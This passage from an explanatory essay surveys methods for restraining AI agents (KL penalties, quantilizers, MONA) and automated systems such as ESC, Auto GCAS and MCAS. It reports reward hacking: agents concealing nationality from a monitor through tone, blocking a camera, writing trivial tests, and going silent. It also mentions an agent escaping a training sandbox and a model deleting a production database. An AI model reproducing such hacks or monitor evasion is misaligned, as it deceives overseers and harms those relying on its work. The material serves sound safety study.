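where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base model's. More exactly, it is the average strength of the evidence, from watching the agent act, that the agent and not the base model chose the actions. Its unit is the nat. If the two behave identically, the divergence is zero. If the agent always does something that the base model does with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), so making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain costs about 6.9 nats. Anything the base model would never do costs an infinite amount.

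The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. A small penalty is associated with more reward hacking, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), while a large one keeps the agent from improving much on the base model. Farquhar and colleagues say that distance from the base model has no direct connection with danger. An oddly worded greeting and an unusual payment can be equally improbable under the base model, and the penalty then treats them the same.

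### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent may depart from human behaviour by making it choose at random among fairly good actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people take, weighted by how often they take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 10% when q = 0.1.

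Any action in that top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are ruled out. If D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

So if copying people would cause an expected harm of C, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most C / q. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose clerks use 1,000 methods equally often to clear a backlog of invoices. One costs the firm £50,000 and the others cost nothing. In the worst case, the costly method also gives the agent the highest reward.

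| How the agent chooses | Chance of the costly method | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random, like a clerk | 1 in 1,000 | £50 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | £500 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | £5,000 |
| Always the highest score | Certain | £50,000 |

According to a comment on the post *Explained simply quantilizers*, drawing N actions from the human distribution and taking the best is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. No action can then become more than N times as likely as it is under the human distribution.

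MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly over repeated decisions, which is a serious problem for agents. If the agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, each step can be ten times as likely as it would be for a person, and the whole sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. A ten-step plan that a clerk would follow once in ten billion attempts could become certain. Choosing among whole plans would make any plan at most ten times as likely, but the designer would then need to know how often people follow each of trillions of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting strategy efficiently, at least in a simplified model with finitely many situations.

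It is also unclear where a trustworthy distribution would come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection and warns that lowering q increases the risk but will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple video games, using recordings of people playing and deliberately flawed rewards. In one game, a figure that was supposed to hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards. Ordinary RL exploited the flawed rewards in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer did clearly better in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed a result. The benefit over imitation is therefore uncertain even in small games.

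### Why a model of people leaves gaps

Both methods work only as well as the base they start from, which in practice is a model that predicts people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference between such a model and the people it predicts can make the KL penalty unreliable for a very capable agent.

Suppose the clerk would never delete the ledger, but a predictor trained on only a few years of records gives deletion a probability of one in a million. An agent that deletes the ledger with the same probability has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the clerk.

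A careful predictor has to leave such gaps, because past behaviour never settles what people would do in a new situation. Suppose the firm is about to pay a supplier in Icelandic krónur for the first time. Two hypotheses fit the records equally well:

- Clerks always behave as they have so far.
- Clerks behave as they have so far until the first payment in krónur, and then do whatever earns the highest reward.

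Anyone who knows how clerks behave would find the second hypothesis absurd. But both make exactly the same predictions until that payment, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. The predictor gives the second less weight only because it takes longer to describe. In the formal theory that Cohen and colleagues use, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. If the second takes 20 more bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. An agent trained by RL can then behave as the second hypothesis describes with a total KL divergence from the predictor of only about 14 nats, however long it continues.

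Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, U the reward function and v any value below the highest the agent could expect to achieve. Then some strategy exists that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(agent ‖ predictor) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here K is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something, d is a small constant and ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The formula includes the last term because the program that searches for the strategy needs the number vξ. If the reward and the event are easy to describe, the agent can get near-maximal reward with little divergence, however safely the people in the data behaved.

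More data hardly helps. As the records grow, the events that have never happened become more complicated to describe, so the agent incurs a larger penalty. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

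The theorem is about an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program, which no real machine can do. It shows that a high-reward strategy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is itself bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that makes this plausible for very advanced agents, but it needn't be true for a narrow task with a good reward.

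### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent built on Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation, while an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A second program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

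The usual fixed penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed it, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. With 10 nats it couldn't force complete silence, but it still used almost the whole budget to move towards it. As in the theorem, most of the nats were used at the start, and staying silent afterwards took few more.

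The budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real lessons has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent differed more from real teachers than from the base model that was supposed to represent them.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. In the 20-nat case, the share of empty turns rose with length, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could miss this.

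A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the student's mood rating was a poor measure of teaching. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment does show that a fairly tight limit let an agent settle into behaviour that hardly resembles a person's. They trained only seven agents and left one out of the results because it had learned too little.

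### Asking for help when the model is unsure

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which two of them developed earlier with Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how people behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

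Suppose three hypotheses remain about what the clerk would do with an unusual invoice:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | Cautious predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a draft | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Write to the supplier | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Pay at once | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | – | 30% |

If one of the three descriptions of the clerk is true, the cautious predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk would. A KL limit relative to this predictor is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the clerk. If the clerk would never pay at once, the agent won't either. In the paper's words, the change replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

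A theorem from the earlier work also shows that requests for help become rarer as the predictor learns, which should limit approval fatigue. But nobody knows how to build the predictor. An exact version would require an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues mention that several models trained side by side might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. Similar models could easily share a wrong assumption and never trigger a request for help.

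### MONA

The second approach drops the comparison with human behaviour and changes what the agent gets credit for. In ordinary RL, an early step earns credit for everything that happens later, which is how the invoice agent could learn to change an order for the sake of a later match. Farquhar and colleagues remove this link in a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. For each action a in situation s, training maximises

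r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second term, the approval, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Ordinary RL would use the rewards the agent later receives instead of this forecast.

The first half of the name refers to this short-sighted (myopic) training, and the second to the far-sighted overseer. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the ones whose steps look useful to the overseer beforehand. An overseer who sees the invoice agent change an order without any sign of a new price will give that step a low score. Seeing no good reason for the change is enough, even if the overseer doesn't notice that it would defeat a later check. The overseer is needed only during training. It may be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a set of written rules.

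Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, each with an opportunity for a multi-step hack.

| Setting | What ordinary RL taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very easy tests, and programs that failed better ones | More varied tests, and programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hints about nationality hidden in the summary | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
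| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera, then pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box |

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the programming task, ordinary RL earned a higher measured reward but produced worse programs, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the wrong agent.

The loan task shows how hard a multi-step hack can be to detect. The researchers made up the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the agent's summary. The agent trained with ordinary RL almost never incurred this penalty, yet scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English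 teacher's identical finances with more doubt. It then used the tone of its summary to make the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

The penalty doesn't seem to be why the agent hid the information. *MONA three month later updates* reports that in one experiment, a sign error turned the penalty into a reward for mentioning nationality openly. The agent still hid it, perhaps because earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality.

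These are small, artificial tests. The language-model tasks had only two steps each. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it otherwise programmed too well for RL to improve it much. The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes. In a fourth, where agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary RL didn't settle on a hack either, so the comparison was inconclusive.

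### What the overseer may look at

MONA fails if the approval depends on what happens as a result. In the loan task, the researchers tried measuring each summary's usefulness by whether a separate, fixed copy of the model reached the right decision after reading it, and used that as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary again, because the fixed copy reacted to the tone. A firm would make the same mistake if it approved the invoice agent's steps by simulating whether the draft would end up "matched".

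The paper lists ways to construct the approval, and the two safest correspond closely to readings of the same-actions rule. In the strictest, the overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step only if it would help them do that. This is similar to the ability reading, since the agent learns only plans that the overseer could complete. In the next, the overseer judges whether the step looks useful for the agent to take, which resembles the judgement reading. Farquhar and colleagues used the second kind in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing it.

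An overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. But the traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the plan's approval without telling anyone why. The overseer would then reward a plan that only the traders understood.

### Harm within a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. And if an overseer can be fooled about a single step, the agent has a reason to fool them. For example, the invoice agent might learn to attach a plausible note about a price rise whenever it changed an order.

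The size of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which can be more than one click. In the discussion under *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a blog post about the paper, one participant suggests allowing perhaps 100 such actions in each step so that the agent can do useful work. But the number of possible combinations then grows again inside the step, where MONA doesn't apply. With 20 tools, even five calls allow 3.2 million sequences. Someone would have to evaluate the step as a whole, and people miss many errors when they review an agent's finished work.

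MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid hacks that take several steps. It removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but an agent could take the first step for some other reason, such as an immediate benefit, and then find the second step rewarding. A model might also have learned to pursue such plans elsewhere. In the grid setting, at least, training with MONA removed the habit from an agent that already blocked the camera.

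### What later work has added

There is still little independent evidence on MONA. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original team's released data to confirm the published figures for the setting with the boxes and the camera. Ordinary RL ended up hacking in 91.5% of cases and doing what the designers wanted in 7.7%, while MONA never hacked and did what the designers wanted in 99.9%. However, Heath did not retrain those agents.

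Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer, which the grid's simplicity makes possible, with one that had to learn from examples. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might become competent, or the hacking might return. The result mainly shows that MONA's usefulness depends on the overseer's forecasts, which would be much harder to make for office work than for two boxes on a grid.

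The original experiments suggest that forecasts needn't be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts in the grid setting, the agent often failed with purely short-sighted training, but it could still succeed if training looked a few steps ahead. When training looked further ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. A developer can choose a point between MONA and ordinary RL, but has to find a safe one, possibly without being able to see the hacks.

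### Good plans that nobody understands

In theory, MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent will earn at least as much reward as an expert if the overseer accurately forecasts how well the expert would do after each step. The agent chooses the best next step each time, whereas an imitator copies the expert's choice.

But the overseer's foresight also limits the agent. MONA discourages plans that people don't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. The researchers say Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, that would be a loss with no benefit. A firm using the invoice agent might lose almost nothing, since it rarely needs a brilliant way to enter invoices.

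For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose hacks people could no longer reliably notice, and suggested using it earlier where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most methods for limiting optimisation had not been tested in frontier systems, and describes myopic training with approval as an exception.

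This advice gives developers little incentive to use MONA. While they can see the hacks, they can correct the reward and keep the benefits of ordinary RL. Once they can't see them, ordinary RL will seem to produce the better agent, as it did in the programming task, and MONA will seem to reduce performance without any benefit. A developer would have to adopt MONA because the argument for it is convincing, or test both agents against a standard that neither agent had influenced. Farquhar and colleagues had such a standard in their separate set of tests, but nobody has one for much of the work that people would most like to delegate.

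## Actions that machines can take and people cannot

A firm loses very little if its invoice agent never finds a strategy as unexpected to people as AlphaGo's Move 37. Other machines are useful only because they can do things that no person can. A strict same-actions rule would forbid some automation that has saved thousands of lives, which is a much more serious objection to the rule than the loss of an overnight search for duplicate payments.

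### Braking one wheel at a time

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a driver whose car has begun to skid. Sensors measure the steering wheel's angle, each road wheel's speed and how fast the car is rotating. A computer works out how sharply the driver is trying to turn and compares this with how sharply the car is turning. If the back of the car is sliding outwards, the computer brakes the outer front wheel. If the front is sliding straight on, it usually brakes the inner rear wheel.

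The driver can't do this, because the car has one brake pedal for all four wheels. A wheel that brakes with force F at a distance d from the car's centre line twists the car with a torque of F × d. The pedal brakes both sides about equally, so the torques cancel:

F × d − F × d = 0

Electronic stability control (ESC) can brake a single wheel, which a driver with one brake pedal cannot do. If it brakes a wheel 0.75 metres from the car's centre line with a force of 3,000 newtons, and no braking on the other side cancels the resulting torque of 2,250 newton metres, the car rotates back towards the course the driver is steering. The driver couldn't approve the correction either, because the car would have spun before anyone could read a prompt. ESC therefore fails the rule whether supervisors must be able to take the action themselves or only to judge it.

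Researchers can't count crashes that never happened. They usually compare the same models of car from before and after the manufacturer fitted ESC. To allow for differences in how much people drive, they also count crashes that ESC couldn't have affected, such as those in which someone hits a stationary car. If A is the number of crashes that ESC might prevent and C the number it couldn't, then

reduction = 1 − (A with ESC / C with ESC) / (A without ESC / C without ESC)

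Suppose the older cars hit 200 fixed objects for every 100 comparison crashes, and the newer ones hit 106. The reduction is then 1 − 1.06/2, or 47%. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated the same reduction for cars hitting fixed objects, using data on fatal crashes up to 2011, and 45% for light trucks and vans. It also estimated that ESC prevented 18% of the multi-vehicle crashes for which the car driver would have been to blame, although that figure was not statistically significant. Across all police-reported crashes, the reduction is much smaller, roughly 8% for cars and 10% for light trucks, since most crashes don't begin with a skid.

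NHTSA estimates that electronic stability control (ESC) saved 1,949 lives in 2015, up from 896 in 2011, and more than 7,000 from 2011 to 2015. These totals are calculated from estimates of the percentage of deaths that ESC prevents. If ESC prevents 47% of the deaths in some type of crash, then every 100 deaths that still happen in cars with ESC imply about 89 prevented deaths (100 × 0.47/0.53), so any error in the percentage carries over into the total. Even if the true number were half as large, it would be hard to justify removing ESC on the grounds that drivers can't do the same thing. A 2007 US regulation instead made ESC compulsory in all new light vehicles built from September 2011, according to Automotive Fleet.

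ESC leaves the driver in charge of where the car goes, because the computer takes the intended course from the steering wheel and helps the car follow it, even towards a wall.

### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) briefly takes over the steering as well. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, can't tell which way is up, or are concentrating on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that 34 such crashes of Air Force F-16s killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004.

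Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground. Any conscious pilot can do the same, so a rule limiting agents to what their supervisors are able to do would allow the manoeuvre, at least if the rule refers to what pilots can do in general. But the pilot can't do it when it is needed, let alone approve it.

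Nellis Air Force Base's *Point of recovery* describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot blacked out and the F-16 began a steep descent from 17,000 feet with its engine at full power. The system rolled the wings level and started a climb. The student then regained consciousness and pulled up harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both figures come from reviewing each incident and judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, not from a comparison with similar aircraft that lacked the system. That judgment is easier when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot was late to react. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*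 reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, in Alaska in 2020. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes that pilot as disoriented.

Another reason to treat the totals as approximate is that they seem to have risen faster than the Air Force forecast. In 2012 it expected Auto GCAS to save 14 F-16s over the rest of the fleet's life. The count reached 12 with most of that life presumably still to come, so either the forecast was cautious or some of those pilots would have pulled up in time without the system. There is better evidence that the system can perform the manoeuvre, because engineers tested more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010.

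The designers also had to decide how far a pilot could interfere. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog on this decision. Pilots wanted final authority, so at first they could override the autopilot at any time. But in tests, an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers therefore stopped pilots from rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can end the recovery by pressing a switch or pushing firmly on the stick.

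Pilots would soon switch off a system that took over during ordinary low flying. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks avoiding needless warnings above recovering the aircraft. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended on few needless activations, on manoeuvres like the ones they would have chosen, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Test pilots see far more of a system's development than most people who have to rely on it.

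### The Boeing 737 MAX

A rule limiting machines to actions their human supervisors can also take would have allowed the automatic system involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pilots themselves adjust on every flight.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, tended to make the nose rise in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the tail wing by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed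 the nose down again.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to an earlier repair in its final report on the crash (2019). The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea soon afterwards.

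The pilots had almost certainly never heard of MCAS. Boeing had left it out of their manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cut-out switches that disconnect the motor moving the tail wing. Another crew had done this in the same aircraft the day before. But these pilots first had to work out which system was causing the trouble, while the faulty sensor also set off warnings about a stall and unreliable airspeed.

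Boeing then sent airlines instructions for this situation, but they weren't enough to prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Ethiopia's accident investigators found that the crew did use the cut-out switches. The pilots then had to move the tail wing back with a hand wheel, which was extremely hard to turn at that speed. After the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

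The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail wing by mistake, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure and the alarms it set off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". The committee also blamed the FAA's weak oversight.

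### Why two of these systems worked

| | Stability control | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Brake single wheels and reduce engine power | Roll upright and pull up | Push the nose down, again and again |
| What it depends on | Several sensors that the computer can compare | The aircraft's position and a terrain map | One sensor |
| What the operator knows about it | Often little, but the driver just keeps steering | Pilots train with it | Nothing, before the first crash |
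| How people tested it | On test tracks, and then against years of crash records | More than 2,000 automatic recoveries | Without the sensor failure that later occurred |
| How to counter it | Steer, since it follows the steering wheel | One switch, or a push on the stick | Trim switches, then two cut-out switches and a hand wheel |

All three had a narrow purpose, so narrowness alone doesn't make a system safe. It does make the other conditions easier to meet, because engineers can test a single-purpose system in most of the situations where it will act. MCAS was also less narrow than it looked, because Boeing limited each push to 2.5 degrees but not the number of pushes. An agent has the same gap if its supervisors cap the size of each payment but not the number of payments.

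How much an operator needs to know about an automated system depends on what they must do to correct its errors. Most drivers couldn't explain electronic stability control, but this does little harm because they can respond to a wrong correction by steering, as they would anyway. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX needed to recognise that MCAS, the plane's automatic trim system, was acting before they could stop it. An override gives much less protection if the operator has to diagnose the problem first than if they can use it by reflex.

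The changes to MCAS after the crashes fit this explanation, and none of them made its actions more like a person's. In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again with software that compares both sensors and leaves MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. Pilots also train for its failure in a simulator.

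### Waymo's 2026 record

Waymo's driverless taxis perform a much broader task without waiting for a supervisor. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless vehicles have to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human controller. Letting a passenger veto the car's braking would make the car more dangerous.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo has an interest in the result, and it depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error in the comparison wouldn't eliminate it. We can learn less about deaths from this mileage, because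 Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death, so ordinary drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over that distance.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

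Nearly any human driver would have understood what the patrol cars were for. The error injured nobody, so it doesn't appear in the injury statistics, and a good average over millions of routine miles is weak evidence of how the cars will handle rare situations like this one. California responded by removing freeways from the cars' action set rather than requiring a person to approve each manoeuvre. The cars stayed on city streets, where they were still giving more than half a million rides a week. When nobody can check a system's decisions in time, it seems sensible for the regulator to allow it where its record is good and withdraw permission where its limits turn out to be unknown.

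### From aircraft to invoices

An AI agent with a general command tool meets few of these conditions. Its purpose is whatever the user has just typed, so nobody can test it the way engineers tested Auto GCAS. Its information often comes from documents that strangers wrote, not from sensors. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank account because of one email, it is relying on a single source, as MCAS did, and an attacker could have written that email. The clerk's phone call to a number already on file provides a second source, and the accounting system can refuse the change if the two don't match.

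Some fast, automatic actions would suit the firm well. The accounting system could freeze all outgoing payments as soon as one account had changed three suppliers' bank details within a minute. No clerk could react that quickly. But the action is narrow, the firm can test it by making three dummy changes, and a clerk can lift the freeze with one button. If the freeze is a mistake, some suppliers get their money a few hours late.

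### Proofs that check themselves

An agent can also safely do what people can't when someone else can check the result, as with the mathematical proof in the first section's table. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the proof dates from 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day.

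A Lean proof consists of steps written so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check each one against fixed rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote the proof, how long the search took or whether the author was trying to deceive anyone. The ability reading would have forbidden OpenAI's models to look for a proof that people had failed to find for 35 years, although checking it requires no trust in the models.

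People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient, but they can make a carelessly written statement true when it doesn't mean what its author intended. A mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, and make sure the proof adds no assumptions of its own. This is usually far less work than following the proof, let alone finding it.

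This arrangement is unusually safe because the statement specifies completely what counts as success, and a failed proof changes nothing outside the computer. Changes to live systems generally have neither property. A program could have confirmed that Grigorev's command would destroy exactly what his Terraform file listed, but not that it was the right file. Business decisions are even harder to check. No program can verify that the firm should change its payment provider, because the answer depends on future prices, how the provider treats its customers and what the owners want.

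For many tasks, a person can check only part of what the machine did. Suppose a firm wants to find duplicate payments among 200,000 old invoices. There are about 20 billion possible pairs, far too many for a clerk to compare. An agent might return 40 suspicious pairs, each of which the clerk can check in a minute, so the clerk can be fairly sure that the reported duplicates are real. The clerk's checks won't reveal duplicates the agent missed, though the firm could plant a few known ones to estimate how many it finds. Even an incomplete search is worth allowing, since missing a duplicate leaves the firm no worse off than before.

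### Limiting how capable AI becomes

In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), their reason is that people might be unable to control a system they could not begin to understand, even if it had exactly the aims they wanted.

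The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a training sandbox. But the proposed limit can't constrain anyone until it is specified.

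OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words (more exactly, the tokens) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a post for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) quotes the post and considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

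Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to relying on loss alone. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, so it leaves out what the model later learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

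Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring them.

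A laboratory limits a model's abilities before anyone deploys it, and that limit covers every use, including finding proofs that a kernel could check. A deployer limits an agent's actions for one job, and can let the same model use a bank account in one deployment but only draft invoices in another.

A token with narrower access would have stopped the model that deleted PocketOS's database. Limiting how capable models can be would not have prevented the deletion, since that model was far less capable than the best models of December 2026. But restricting an agent's actions works only while the agent cannot escape its sandbox and the people who approve its plans can tell good ones from bad. A sufficiently capable model might overcome both safeguards, and then only a limit on what laboratories build or release would help.
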